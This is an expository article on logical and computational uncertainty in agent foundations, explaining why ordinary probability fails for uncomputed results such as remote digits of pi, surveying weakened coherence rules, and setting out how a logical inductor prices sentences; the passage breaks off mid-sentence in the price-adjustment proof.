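# Computational uncertainty in agent foundations: probabilities for uncomputed results and algorithms with provable guarantees

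## What is uncertainty about an uncomputed result, and why does ordinary probability not describe it?

Computational uncertainty is uncertainty about the result of a fully specified computation that an agent has not carried out. The agent may know the exact program and input, which together determine the result, and still not know the result. Logical uncertainty is the broader term for uncertainty about whether a mathematical statement is true or provable. Both belong to agent foundations, a field that seeks mathematical accounts of what it means for an agent to reason and act well. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) made logical uncertainty one of the field's research topics and described it as the study of reliable reasoning with limited deductive ability.

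*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent choosing between two options. One gives a reward equal to the 10^100-th binary digit of pi, which is either 0 or 1. The other gives a certain reward of 0.6. Under standard decision theory, the agent should compute the digit, bet on it if it is 1, and otherwise take the 0.6. No real agent can do this, because the number of steps that known methods need to compute a single digit grows at least in proportion to the digit's position, and 10^100 is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody knows whether a faster method could even guess the digit better than chance.

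Most people would take the 0.6, and could justify it by saying that the digits of pi look like coin flips, so the digit is worth about a half. The expected utility of an option is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. For the digit, this is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 0.5, which is less than 0.6. But the ordinary rules of probability do not allow a probability of 1/2 here.

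### Doubt about an input and doubt about an output

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer with one input wire and one output wire. An observer who knows the program may still be unsure of the output because the input is hidden. For example, the input might depend on a coin toss that the observer did not see. Thinking cannot reveal how the coin landed, so the observer has to look, and Bayes' theorem then describes how to revise the probabilities. But suppose that nothing is hidden and the program computes whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is even or odd. An observer who has not done the calculation is also unsure of this output, but there is nothing left to observe, and thinking is enough to settle it. In practice the two kinds of uncertainty are usually mixed, as when a navigator is unsure both of the ship's position and of what that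 position implies about the course.

Computational uncertainty requires only that the agent has not finished a calculation, even one that any laptop could do, such as finding the 87,653rd digit.

Probability theory handles the coin and fails on the digit, and the reason takes only a few lines. The usual axioms are Kolmogorov's, which have the status of orthodoxy according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*. They require that probabilities are never negative, that a certainty has probability 1, and that the probabilities of incompatible events add up. Suppose now that A implies B. Then B can come about together with A or without A, and since these are incompatible,

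P(B) = P(A) + P(B without A).

The last term is at least zero, so P(A) ≤ P(B): a statement is never more probable than what follows from it.

Let A be "1 + 1 = 2", which has probability 1, and let B be "the 10^100-th binary digit of pi is 1". If the digit is 1, then B follows from the laws of arithmetic, so A cannot hold while B fails, and P(B) must be at least P(A), which is 1. If the digit is 0, the same argument gives probability 1 to "the digit is 0", so P(B) is 0. An agent who assigns B a probability of one half therefore breaks the rules of probability whichever value the digit has. Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that a perfect Bayesian, a reasoner whose beliefs obey these rules exactly, must be at least as sure of any true claim about a digit of pi as of 1 + 1 = 2.

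Such a reasoner also cannot learn anything by calculating. Every correct result has probability 1 before the calculation, and conditioning on a statement with probability 1 changes no other probability.

### Sure losses that nobody can arrange

A well-known defence of the axioms is based on betting. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose money whatever happens. For example, someone who pays 0.6 for a ticket worth 1 if it rains, and 0.6 for a ticket worth 1 if it does not, spends 1.2 for a certain return of 1. Bruno de Finetti proved that an agent's prices are safe from every Dutch book exactly when each price equals the bet's expected payoff under a single probability distribution.

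*Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2019) applies de Finetti's betting game to a digit of pi. A bookie names a price p for a quantity X. A gambler then chooses a stake a, positive or negative, and the bookie receives a × (X − p). Suppose X is the sixth decimal digit of pi, which is 2. A bookie who has forgotten the digit names 4.5, the average of the ten digits. If the gambler chooses a stake of 1, the bookie receives 2 − 4.5 = −2.5, a loss in every possible state of the world. The gambler can guarantee the bookie a loss at any price other than 2.

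This argument that the forgetful bookie is irrational depends on a gambler who knows the digit. A bookie who names 0.5 for the 10^100-th binary digit will certainly lose 0.5 to a gambler who puts the right sign on a stake of 1, but finding the right sign requires computing the digit, which in practice no one can do. It is hard to see why an agent should arrange its beliefs to guard against a bet that no one can choose on purpose. Garrabrant and colleagues take this view and ask for protection only against betting strategies that an efficient algorithm could construct.

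The strict rules assume logical omniscience, which means that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Leonard Savage, whose axioms underlie much of modern decision theory, was uneasy about this assumption. In a 1967 passage quoted by Seidenfeld and colleagues, he remarked that a person betting on a remote digit of pi would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He wondered whether the theory could allow for "the cost of thinking", but was inclined to believe that any such change would entail a paradox, though he could not prove it. Such a change does risk a regress, because working out whether a calculation is worth its cost is itself a calculation with a cost. Oesterheld and colleagues add that omniscience can lead to contradictions when an agent's environment contains a prediction of the agent's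 own choice, as it does whenever two players reason about each other.

Treating pi as an unknown constant to be measured by experiment obeys the axioms of probability, but it does not describe uncertainty about a calculation. Seidenfeld and colleagues examine a scheme of this kind, based on an idea of the statistician I. J. Good. An assistant draws random points in a circle and tells a statistician how many fall in a certain region. The region is an inscribed square, so the true proportion is 2/π, but the statistician does not know this and can start with an even spread of belief over all proportions. In their example, 10^16 draws give a proportion of 0.63661977236, and the statistician becomes more than 99.9 percent sure that the true proportion lies in a narrow range around that figure. The assistant can translate that range into near-certainty that the sixth decimal of pi is 2. The scheme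 works only if the assistant does not reveal that the region is a square, because the axioms require a statistician who knows the shape to know the proportion already. The statistician is therefore uncertain about a hidden fact about the region, rather than about the result of a calculation.

### Three kinds of mathematical doubt

A distant digit of pi is the simplest case, because a known program will print it and stop. The digit's value is also provable in ordinary arithmetic, so an agent is uncertain about it only because it lacks the time to work it out.

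An open conjecture is different because no known procedure is sure to settle it. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) still treated it as a conjecture on 4 December 2026. If it is false, a search through the even numbers will eventually find an exception. If it is true, the search will run forever. The Collatz conjecture might be false without a search ever revealing it. It states that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, and tripled and increased by 1 when odd, as in 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. A starting number whose sequence grew without limit would refute the conjecture, but running the sequence would never show that it grows without limit. According to ProofAtlas, a website for computer-checked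 mathematics, the full conjecture is still open.

The Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, used to be the standard example of this uncertainty, and Garrabrant and colleagues opened their paper with it. It stopped being a suitable example when Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November 2026 that a formally verified proof had been found, an event of "enormous historic significance" according to the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). Under the ordinary rules of probability, anyone who accepted the axioms behind the proof should have given the hypothesis probability 1 ever since Riemann stated it in 1859, so the announcement should not have surprised them.

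The remaining kind of doubt concerns independent statements, which the axioms neither prove nor refute. For example, the continuum hypothesis, about the possible sizes of infinite sets, is independent of the standard axioms of set theory, provided those axioms are consistent. Ordinary probability has less trouble with such a statement than with a digit of pi. Some mathematical structures that satisfy the axioms make the statement true and others make it false, so the inequality P(A) ≤ P(B) does not force its probability to 0 or 1. But there is no way to settle a bet on the statement, since the axioms allow no proof either way.

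How much of this a theory must cover depends on its purpose. A theory that assigns a probability to every sentence of a mathematical language must cover all three kinds, including sentences that no proof will decide. A theory that compares estimates with correct answers, or counts the rewards an agent collects, needs to cover only computations that finish. It deals with Goldbach's conjecture only through finite questions, such as whether a particular forty-digit even number is the sum of two primes.

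### Feasible, unpredictable, and second best

A theory that replaces omniscience with something attainable needs a standard of feasible computation. The usual one is polynomial time, which means that the running time is bounded by some fixed power of the input's length. Long multiplication qualifies, since multiplying two d-digit numbers by the school method takes roughly d² steps. Stepping through the digits of pi to a given position does not, because the input is the position, and its length is the number of digits needed to write it. The number 10^100 has only 333 digits in binary. A program limited to the cube of that length gets about 37 million steps, which a modern computer can run in less than a second, but reaching that position one digit at a time takes 10^100 steps. The standard is rough, since it also counts a program as feasible if its running time grows with the hundredth power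 of the input's length, and such a program is useless in practice.

Feasibility also gives a meaning to the remark that the digits of pi look like coin flips. A pseudorandom sequence is fully determined, but no algorithm with a given limit on computing time can predict it better than chance. Oesterheld and colleagues make this precise with selection rules. A rule picks out infinitely many places in the sequence in advance, using only a limited amount of computing time and whatever information is already available. The sequence is pseudorandom with mean 1/2 if, for every such rule, the terms at the selected places average 1/2 in the long run. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on has the right overall average but fails the test, because the rule "take every second term" selects only ones. For the digits of pi at positions 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, no one knows a quick rule that selects terms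 with the wrong average, and no one has proved that none exists. Whether a digit can be treated as a coin flip also depends on the available information, since an agent that reads the trillionth digit in a book has no reason to treat it as one.

Regret measures performance instead of prediction. It is the reward that an agent missed by not following the best policy in some comparison class. Suppose an agent chooses between betting on a digit and taking a sure 0.6 ten times, with a different digit each time, and five of the digits are ones. If it bets every time, it collects 5. The policy "always take the 0.6" would have collected 6, so the agent's regret against that policy is 1. Now add to the class a program that knows every digit. It bets on the five ones, takes 0.6 in the other five rounds, and collects 8. Even an agent that sensibly took the 0.6 every time now has a regret of 2. Counting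 this as a failure would again hold the agent to a standard of omniscience, so theories of bounded agents restrict the comparison to policies with limited computing power.

### Judging beliefs or judging performance

One family of theories keeps probabilities for mathematical statements and defines which ones are good for a reasoner who has not finished thinking. The most developed example is the logical inductor of Garrabrant and colleagues, a sequence of prices for mathematical sentences that no efficiently computable trader can exploit without limit. The other family uses no such probabilities and instead requires an algorithm that provably performs well compared with a class of rivals. An example is the boundedly rational inductive agent of Oesterheld and colleagues, which does not overestimate its own rewards and rejects a more promising hypothesis only after tests have discredited that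 hypothesis.

Both families include theorems, but the theorems are about different things, as the digits of pi illustrate. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if late decimal digits of pi are hard to predict, a logical inductor learns to assign a probability of about 10 percent to the statement that the nth digit is a 7, for large n. An agent would still need a rule for using that probability to make a choice. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a result about reward. If one option in each of a series of decisions has pseudorandom payoffs with a given mean, their agent's average reward is at least that mean in the limit. The agent can achieve this without estimating how likely it is that a particular digit is 1. The difference is one of emphasis, though, because their agent also makes estimates, but of its own reward.

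Neither result determines how to bet on the 10^100-th digit alone. Both apply to a long series of similar questions, so an agent could meet either standard and still get any one early question badly wrong. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this. They hold that a rational agent must eventually bet at even odds on remote binary digits of pi if these are pseudorandom, but need not do so "out-of-the-box". They also hold that no theory could determine the odds at which two colleagues should bet on Goldbach's conjecture.

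## Can the rules of probability be weakened to fit a reasoner who has not finished thinking?

*Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability* (Hosni and Landes, 2023) states the rules of probability in terms of which statements entail or exclude one another. Beliefs that obey these rules are called coherent. The entailment rule, P(A) ≤ P(B) whenever A implies B, applies even when nobody has noticed the implication. From 1950 onwards, several philosophers and statisticians tried to weaken the rules so that a limited reasoner could follow them.

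### Rules for what a person has noticed

I. J. Good, who also devised the scheme of the statistician and the assistant, saw in 1950 that coherence requires omniscience, and he proposed a weaker condition. Two statements that entail each other must normally have the same probability, but Good required this only once the person has seen that they are equivalent. A probability can then change through thought alone, and Good later called this a "dynamic probability". In chess, for example, the rules and the position already determine who would win with perfect play, but a player who analyses the position for ten minutes has good reason to revise the probability of a win.

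Ian Hacking loosened the entailment rule in 1967. A person can know A, know that A implies B, and still not know B, because they have not put the two together. Until they do, Hacking allows B to be less probable for them than A. This permits a probability of 1/2 for a remote binary digit of pi, since nobody has deduced the digit from arithmetic. It also permits much worse beliefs, such as a probability of 0.9 for each of two claims about a program's output that exclude each other, if the person has not noticed that they do. Seidenfeld and colleagues ask what remains of the distinction between coherent and incoherent beliefs if the agent decides which possibilities count. Garrabrant and colleagues add that suspending a rule until someone proves the implication does not settle what the probabilities should be before the proof, when people often already suspect the connection.

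Daniel Garber (1983) kept the rules and changed the statements to which they apply. In his scheme, "A entails B" is a further sentence with its own probability, and the reasoner may be unsure of it. One extra rule gives the sentence its meaning: anyone who is certain of both A and "A entails B" must be certain of B. Garber wanted to explain how a scientist can learn from old evidence. Astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way that Newton's theory could not explain. When general relativity accounted for the shift, they took this as strong evidence for the new theory, although a fact that already has probability 1 cannot change any other probability. In Garber's scheme, what they learned was the entailment. Suppose a physicist gives the theory a probability of 0.2, and gives "the theory entails the shift" a probability of 0.6 if the theory is true and 0.2 if it is false.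 After learning that the entailment holds, the physicist should give the theory a probability of

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.12 / 0.28 ≈ 0.43.

Garber's rules allow this rise but do not require it. A physicist who thought the entailment equally likely in both cases would stay at 0.2. Garber's reasoner must still be certain of every statement that the words "and", "or" and "not" alone make true. A truth table for a statement built from a hundred simpler ones has 2^100 rows, more than 10^30.

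In 2004 Haim Gaifman instead limited the set of sentences that the reasoner has to consider. Only deductions that stay inside the set constrain the reasoner's probabilities, and thinking for longer means enlarging the set. For example, a thousand-line calculation might lead from the laws of arithmetic to a digit of pi. If the set contains every line, each line is certain because it follows from earlier ones, so the digit's value has probability 1. If the set contains only the first and last lines, the last may have a probability of 1/10.

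Seidenfeld and colleagues object that real mathematical doubt may not follow any of these weakened rules. A person can be unsure of a long statement that Garber's rules make certain, or can overlook a consequence even when every line of its proof is in Gaifman's set. They also object that none of the proposals includes a decision theory for acting on the weakened probabilities. This second objection is weaker against Garber, because his probabilities form an ordinary distribution over a larger collection of sentences, so an agent can use them to calculate expected utilities. But his theory does not account for the computation this requires.

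### Measuring incoherence instead of forbidding it

Seidenfeld and colleagues prefer to keep the rules, accept that anyone with mathematical doubts breaks them, and measure how badly. De Finetti's betting game only separates incoherent beliefs, which allow a sure loss, from coherent ones. Rounding a set of probabilities to either ten decimal places or two can make them incoherent, but the two faults are hardly equally serious. A rate of incoherence measures the severity by comparing the sure loss with the amount at risk.

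In their example, a bookie will pay 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 for tickets on three statements, exactly one of which is true. The statements might be that the answer to a long calculation leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 2 on division by 3. Each ticket is worth 1 if its statement is true and nothing otherwise. A gambler who sells the bookie all three tickets collects 1.5 and pays out 1, so the bookie loses 0.5 whatever the remainder is. The most that the bookie could lose on the three tickets, taken one at a time, is 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.2 = 1.5, so

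rate of loss = 0.5 / 1.5 = 1/3.

Dividing the gain by the gambler's own risk gives a different figure. If the gambler sells only the tickets priced at 0.6 and 0.7, they collect 1.3 and pay out at most 1, for a sure gain of 0.3. They risk 0.4 on one ticket and 0.3 on the other, so the rate of gain is 0.3/0.7, or 3/7. Selling all three tickets would give a rate of only 1/3.

With this measure, we can advise someone whose beliefs are already incoherent. Suppose the three prices are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which add up to 0.9. The bookie must now price a bet on the third statement against the first, which is called off if the second is true. Bayes' formula gives 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.4) = 2/3, and Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that this price does not increase the bookie's rate of loss. They also prove that an incoherent reasoner can learn. The statistician who estimates 2/π from random points in a circle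 no longer needs an assistant to hide the shape of the region. The statistician can know the shape, start with an even spread of belief, though this is incoherent, and apply Bayes' rule to the draws. The beliefs then almost surely converge on 2/π, and the rate of incoherence falls to zero.

This approach gives less guidance on which price to name before any calculation. For a single fixed quantity, one of the measures used by Seidenfeld and colleagues is the distance between the price and the true value, and the bookie cannot work out that distance without knowing the answer. Averaging it over many questions would not help in choosing prices, and they do not propose doing so. If 60 percent of the digits in some binary series are ones and nobody can predict which, a price of 0.6 misses by 0.48 on average, while a price of 1 misses by only 0.4, so the average distance favours false certainty.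 Averaging the squared distance avoids this problem, since the result is 0.24 for a price of 0.6 and 0.4 for a price of 1.

### Coherence as the end point of thinking

Another line of work starts from the beliefs that a reasoner would have after unlimited thought. Gaifman began it in 1964, forty years before his proposal for limited reasoners, by defining coherent probabilities for all the sentences of a formal language. For arithmetic, the usual starting point is Peano's axioms, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A coherent distribution gives probability 1 to everything that the axioms prove, and for any sentences A and B it satisfies

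P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

One can picture a coherent distribution as a random choice among complete descriptions of the numbers. Each description labels every sentence true or false, consistently with the axioms, and a sentence's probability is the chance that the chosen description labels it true. The axioms settle every digit of pi, so the digits are the same in all the descriptions, which differ only on sentences the axioms neither prove nor disprove. A coherent distribution therefore gives probability 1 to every provable sentence, and a limited reasoner can at best move towards one.

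Abram Demski described a suitable distribution in 2012. His procedure draws sentences at random, favouring short ones, and adds each to a growing list unless it contradicts the sentences already there. A sentence's probability is the chance that the list will eventually imply it. No program is guaranteed to find every contradiction, since some appear only after very long proofs. But if a program searches up to a time limit and repeats the search with ever higher limits, its estimates converge to Demski's probabilities.

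A program can at best converge to coherent probabilities for arithmetic, because no program can calculate them to within 1/4. Suppose one could. Then a programmer could use it to write another program, Q, that estimates the probability of the sentence "Q prints 0" and prints 1 if the estimate is above 1/2, and 0 otherwise. Since Q always finishes, the axioms prove what it prints. If Q prints 0, the sentence has probability 1, so the estimate is at least 3/4 and Q should have printed 1. If Q prints 1, the sentence has probability 0, so the estimate is at most 1/4 and Q should have printed 0. Both cases are contradictory, so the supposed program cannot exist.

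Beliefs that converge to coherent probabilities can still be arbitrarily bad in the meantime. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a long computation, prg(7), and the claims that it outputs 0 and that it outputs 1. A reasoner could give both claims a probability of 100 percent until the computation finishes, then switch to the correct answer, and still be coherent in the limit. A good reasoner would notice much earlier that the claims exclude each other. More generally, replacing the first trillion estimates for every sentence with arbitrary numbers would not change the limit.

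### Learning from examples, and why no program can do all of it

Coherence in the limit also does not ensure that a reasoner learns from examples. Someone who has checked Goldbach's conjecture for a billion even numbers might expect their confidence to approach certainty as the checks continue. A condition from Gaifman's work makes this possible by requiring the probability of "every number has property F" to equal the limit of the probabilities of "0 has F", "0 and 1 have F", "0, 1 and 2 have F", and so on.

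Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, combine Gaifman's condition with a ban on dogmatism, which means that no statement that might be true can have probability zero. They have to soften the ban slightly, because Gaifman's condition excludes situations in which a general claim fails only for an object that the language cannot name. Together, the two requirements let a reasoner learn a general claim from successful checks. The claim's probability after n successful checks is its starting probability divided by the starting probability that all n checks succeed. If the claim starts at 0.3, the divisor falls towards 0.3 as n grows, so the claim's probability rises towards 1. It is 0.5 when the divisor is 0.6, 0.75 when the divisor is 0.4, and about 0.97 when the divisor is 0.31.

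Hutter and colleagues prove that distributions with these properties exist and construct them explicitly, but no program can approximate these constructions. The reason is easiest to see in a distribution that satisfies Gaifman's condition and also gives probability 1 to the axioms of arithmetic. Every correct calculation then has probability 1 and every incorrect one has probability 0. If every case of a general statement has probability 1, Gaifman's condition gives the statement itself probability 1, and a single false case gives it probability 0. The same argument extends to statements with any number of nested "for every" and "there is" clauses, so every true sentence of arithmetic has probability 1 and every false one has probability 0. If a program's estimates converged to these values, a sentence would be true exactly when its estimates eventually stayed above 1/2. The language of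 arithmetic can express that condition, but Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences.

Will Sawin and Demski reached a stronger result in July 2013 at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that works on agent foundations. It applies even if the reasoner has to learn only from the simplest generalisations, such as Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 passes a test that a program can finish. The Collatz conjecture has an extra layer, since it says that every starting number leads to 1 after some number of steps. MIRI's *New report* (2014) summarises the result for computable beliefs that converge. If they approach certainty about every true statement of the simpler form and meet some plausible coherence conditions, they give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to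 some short true statements of the Collatz form, and so end up nearly certain of falsehoods.

A computable theory therefore has to give something up. Garrabrant and colleagues later kept coherence in the limit and the ban on dogmatism, but gave up certainty from examples. Their reasoner can check case after case of a true but unprovable generalisation, and the probability it assigns to the generalisation can still converge to a value below 1.

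### Relations between statements and frequencies among them

A reasoner's beliefs at a finite time can be held to standards besides coherence. In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) observe that if 25 percent of the questions in some class have had the answer yes, a quick guess at the probability of yes for another should be close to 0.25. A theory that describes only beliefs in the limit misses this, because the probability of yes for each question that a proof can settle ends at 0 or 1.

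Their test case is a tower of powers, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with 7,625,597,484,987 threes. Nobody is ever likely to learn its first digit, but it is a power of 3, and the first digits of powers of 3 follow a known pattern. The first digit of 3^k is 1 when the fractional part of k × log₁₀ 3 is less than log₁₀ 2. These fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1 as k grows, so the share of powers that begin with 1 approaches log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301. Six of the first twenty powers begin with 1. So 0.301 seems the only reasonable probability that the tower's first digit is 1.

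A program can pass this one test if its programmer writes in the number. The general version requires the program to assign the right frequency as the probability for every class of sentences whose answers form a pseudorandom sequence. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues prove that one program passes it. The program looks for a simple class that contains the new sentence, checks that other quick rules do not pick out a part of the class with a clearly different frequency of true sentences, and uses the frequency among the answers it already has. It is far too slow for practical use, and it is not designed to become coherent, even in the limit.

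By 2016 a reasoner at a finite time faced two demands, and MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* announced a separate solution to each. One paper introduced inductive coherence, which concerns logical relations. Given a series of pairs of statements, such as "this program outputs an odd number" and "this program outputs an even number", an inductively coherent reasoner eventually gives the members of each pair probabilities that add up to at most 1, even before it can run the programs or prove that the pattern holds. One example is a modified form of Demski's distribution, described in the online series *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, that draws random programs instead of random sentences.

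The other paper dealt with frequencies and used the results of small computations to learn to predict large ones. A forecaster predicts a stream of results, but each answer may arrive after an arbitrarily long delay. While it waits, the forecaster may make a million predictions that all depend on the same unknown fact, so one piece of bad luck can outweigh a long record of good judgement. Even the best possible forecaster might have an average regret that never shrinks to zero. The paper's algorithm therefore scores forecasters on widely spaced predictions that are independent of one another. When chance determines the results, the algorithm converges to the best available probabilities, but the bounds on how long this takes are very weak.

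Meeting one demand does not help much with the other. A reasoner that always gives "the nth digit of pi is 0" a probability of 1, and every other digit a probability of 0, correctly treats the ten claims as mutually exclusive, but it is wrong about nine times in ten if the digits are evenly spread. A reasoner that relies on frequencies might place "the output is odd" and "the output is even" in different classes, each with 60 percent true statements, and so give them probabilities that add up to 1.2. MIRI reported that the methods for the two problems were hard to reconcile and left open whether a single algorithm could solve both. Garrabrant and colleagues found one later that year, the logical inductor, by returning to betting and limiting the gamblers' computing power.

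## How does a logical inductor set its probabilities?

Garrabrant and colleagues define a condition on probabilities, the logical induction criterion, and give an algorithm that satisfies it. In both, a sentence's probability serves as the price of a share that is worth 1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner who gives the sentence a probability of 0.7 must buy or sell as many shares at 0.7 as the other side wants.

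### Prices, proofs and possible worlds

In this theory, a market is a computable sequence of daily price lists. Each list gives every sentence of a formal language a price between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues picture the reasoner filling in a large spreadsheet, with a row for every sentence and a new column each day. The spreadsheet records what the reasoner believes so far, rather than what it could work out. For example, most people know at once that 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even, but they have to count if the row of ones is much longer. The entry for the longer sum is whatever the reasoner has written there so far, even if counting would be easy.

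A logical inductor gets its facts from a deductive process, a program that lists more and more proved theorems. D_n is the finite set of all the theorems listed by day n. In the standard example, D_n contains every theorem that can be proved from Peano's axioms in at most n characters. The algorithm receives no explanation of what the theorems mean. If every basic sentence has a number, the algorithm might learn one day that at least one of sentences 92305 and 19666 is true, and that sentence 8517 is false.

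A world is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence. The worlds still possible on day n are those that make everything in D_n true and treat "and", "or" and "not" correctly. The definition requires only these two conditions because a program can check them with a finite truth table. Some worlds therefore remain possible for a while even though they contradict arithmetic. For example, suppose a program prints a single number, and let A be the sentence "the program prints 0 on input 7" and B the sentence "the program prints 1 on input 7". A and B cannot both be true, but a world in which both are true remains possible until the deductive process lists a theorem that excludes it.

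### Traders

A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy for each day. The strategy gives a formula for each of finitely many sentences. Each formula uses the prices up to and including that day to calculate how many shares to buy, with a negative number meaning a sale. It may use prices, fractions, addition, multiplication, the larger of two numbers, and a form of division that never divides by anything less than 1. These restrictions make every formula continuous, so a tiny change in the prices makes only a tiny change in the number of shares traded.

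The trader pays the day's price for each share it buys and receives that price for each share it sells. Suppose it buys four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.90, sells three of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 0.05, and sells one of Goldbach's conjecture at 0.98. The net cost is 3.60 − 0.15 − 0.98 = 2.47. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" are worth 4 and the trader owes 1 on the conjecture, so it gains 4 − 1 − 2.47 = 0.53. If the conjecture is false, the trader owes nothing on it and gains 1.53.

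A trader is efficiently computable if a program can write its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. *Logical Inductor Notation and Definitions*, an online guide to the theory, points out that this program does not take market prices as input. Only the formula it writes depends on prices, so the algorithm that sets the prices can read the formula first.

A trader can make money without any view about which sentences are true. One example trader in Garrabrant and colleagues' paper buys either a sentence or its double negation, whichever is cheaper, and sells the other. It profits from any gap between the two prices, whatever the sentence is about. The usual methods of combining expert advice, by contrast, require every expert to make forecasts.

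### What counts as exploitation

A trader's holdings are the cash and shares it has accumulated from all its trades so far. Each world determines the value of every share, and therefore the trader's net worth. A trader exploits a market, relative to a deductive process, if its net worth has a lower limit but no upper limit across every day n and every world still possible on day n. Such a trader could gain without limit while risking only a limited amount.

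Suppose a reasoner prices sentences A and B at 0.7 each every day. A trader could add the two prices, subtract 1, multiply by 2.5, and sell that many shares of each sentence if the result is positive. Here the result is 2.5 × 0.4 = 1, so the trader sells one share of each and receives 1.40. Whether the trader gains or loses on one day's trade depends on which of the sentences are true.

| World | Trader owes on A | Trader owes on B | Net result |
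|---|---|---|---|
| The program prints 0 | 1 | 0 | +0.40 |
| The program prints 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.40 |
| The program prints something else | 0 | 0 | +1.40 |
| A and B are both true (possible only until a theorem excludes it) | 1 | 1 | −0.60 |

If the deductive process lists the theorem "A and B are not both true" on day 5, the trader's worst position comes on day 4, when it is down 2.40 in the world where both are true. The theorem rules out that world, so from day 5 on the trader is ahead by at least 0.40 for every day it has traded, including the first four. After 100 days its net worth is at least 40 and might be 140. If the reasoner never changes the prices, the trader exploits the market, even if it never learns what the program prints.

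The profit counts even if no share ever pays out. Suppose a trader buys ten shares of the continuum hypothesis at 0.20 and ten shares of its negation at 0.30, for a total of 5. In every possible world, exactly one of the two sentences is true, so the shares are worth 10 and the trader's profit is 5. This holds even though the axioms of set theory can't prove either sentence.

The lower limit rules out profits that depend on ever larger risks. A trader might buy 10 shares and sell them at a higher price, then do the same with 100 shares, then 1,000, and so on. It makes money every time, but the amount it could lose before each sale grows without limit, so it does not exploit the market.

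A market satisfies the logical induction criterion relative to a deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market relative to that process. Such a market is called a logical inductor over that process. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every deductive process there is a program that computes a logical inductor. They prove this by describing the program and checking that it works.

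### Combining all the traders into one

The logical inductor first needs a list of all the efficient traders. No procedure can always tell whether a program runs in polynomial time, so the list pairs every program with every polynomial and uses the polynomial as a time limit. If a program does not produce a valid strategy for the day within its time limit, it makes no trade that day. Every pair then behaves as an efficient trader, and every efficient trader appears somewhere in the list. Only the first n traders on the list take part on day n.

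The program caps what each trader can lose before it adds all their orders together and looks for prices at which the total makes no profit. Without the cap, one trader's losses could offset another's gains, so the total might make no profit even while the second trader exploited the market.

Suppose the cap is 2 and the trader is already down 1.50 in one possible world. If today's trade would lose another 1 in that world, the program halves the whole trade, so the loss stops at exactly 2. Because the trader would have been down 2.50 without the cap, the program blocks all its trades from the next day onwards. A trader whose losses always stay below the cap is unaffected.

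Nobody knows in advance how much a trader will have to risk before it succeeds. The trader that sells A and B at 0.7 is down 2.40 in one possible world before the theorem arrives, so a cap of 1 or 2 would stop it too early. The program therefore includes a copy of every trader for every whole-number cap, and the copy of this trader with a cap of 3 keeps trading.

All the copies then go into one weighted sum, which Garrabrant and colleagues call the trading firm. The copy of the kth trader with a cap of b has its orders multiplied by 2^(−k−b), so traders further down the list and copies with larger caps count for less. The most that the firm can ever lose is the sum of all the caps times their weights. This is

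(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) × (1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 + 3 × 1/8 + …) = 1 × 2 = 2.

Suppose the third trader on the list exploits the market and a cap of 5 is large enough for it. Its copy with that cap has a weight of 2^(−8), or 1/256. When this copy is ahead by 25,600, it contributes 100 to the firm. The other copies together cannot have lost more than 2, so the firm is ahead by at least 98. The copy's possible gains have no upper limit, so the firm's don't either. If any efficient trader exploits the market, the firm does too, so the program only has to prevent the firm from exploiting it.

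The firm contains infinitely many copies, but its orders for a single day can be computed in finitely many steps. For each trader, there is a cap too large to have made any difference so far. The copies with even larger caps all place the same order, and their weights add up to a simple fraction. In a comment on Yuan's blog post *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016), Oscar Cunningham notes that the firm is not itself an efficient trader. It does not need to be, because the program only has to be able to compute the firm's orders.

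*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) extends the same argument to bets on sentences that no finite check can settle, using the same definition of exploitation. If one agent exploited the prices, the combination of all the agents would too, because the others can spend only what they have been allotted. But the combination always holds equal numbers of shares for and against each sentence, so it cannot make a profit.

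### Finding prices that leave the firm no profit

In the next step, the day's prices have to respond to the firm's orders, which themselves depend on those prices. Because the orders vary continuously with the prices, it is possible to find prices that fit the orders they produce.

This is easy to see when there is only one sentence. The firm's order changes continuously with the price, so if it would buy shares at a price of 0 and sell them at a price of 1, it must do neither at some price in between. If it would buy at every price, the program sets the price to 1, and a share bought at 1 can never make a profit. If it would sell at every price, the program sets the price to 0.

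With many sentences, the order for each one may depend on the prices of all the others, so the program cannot deal with them one at a time. The proof uses an adjustment rule for the whole price list:

new price = old price + number of shares the firm would buy at the old prices,

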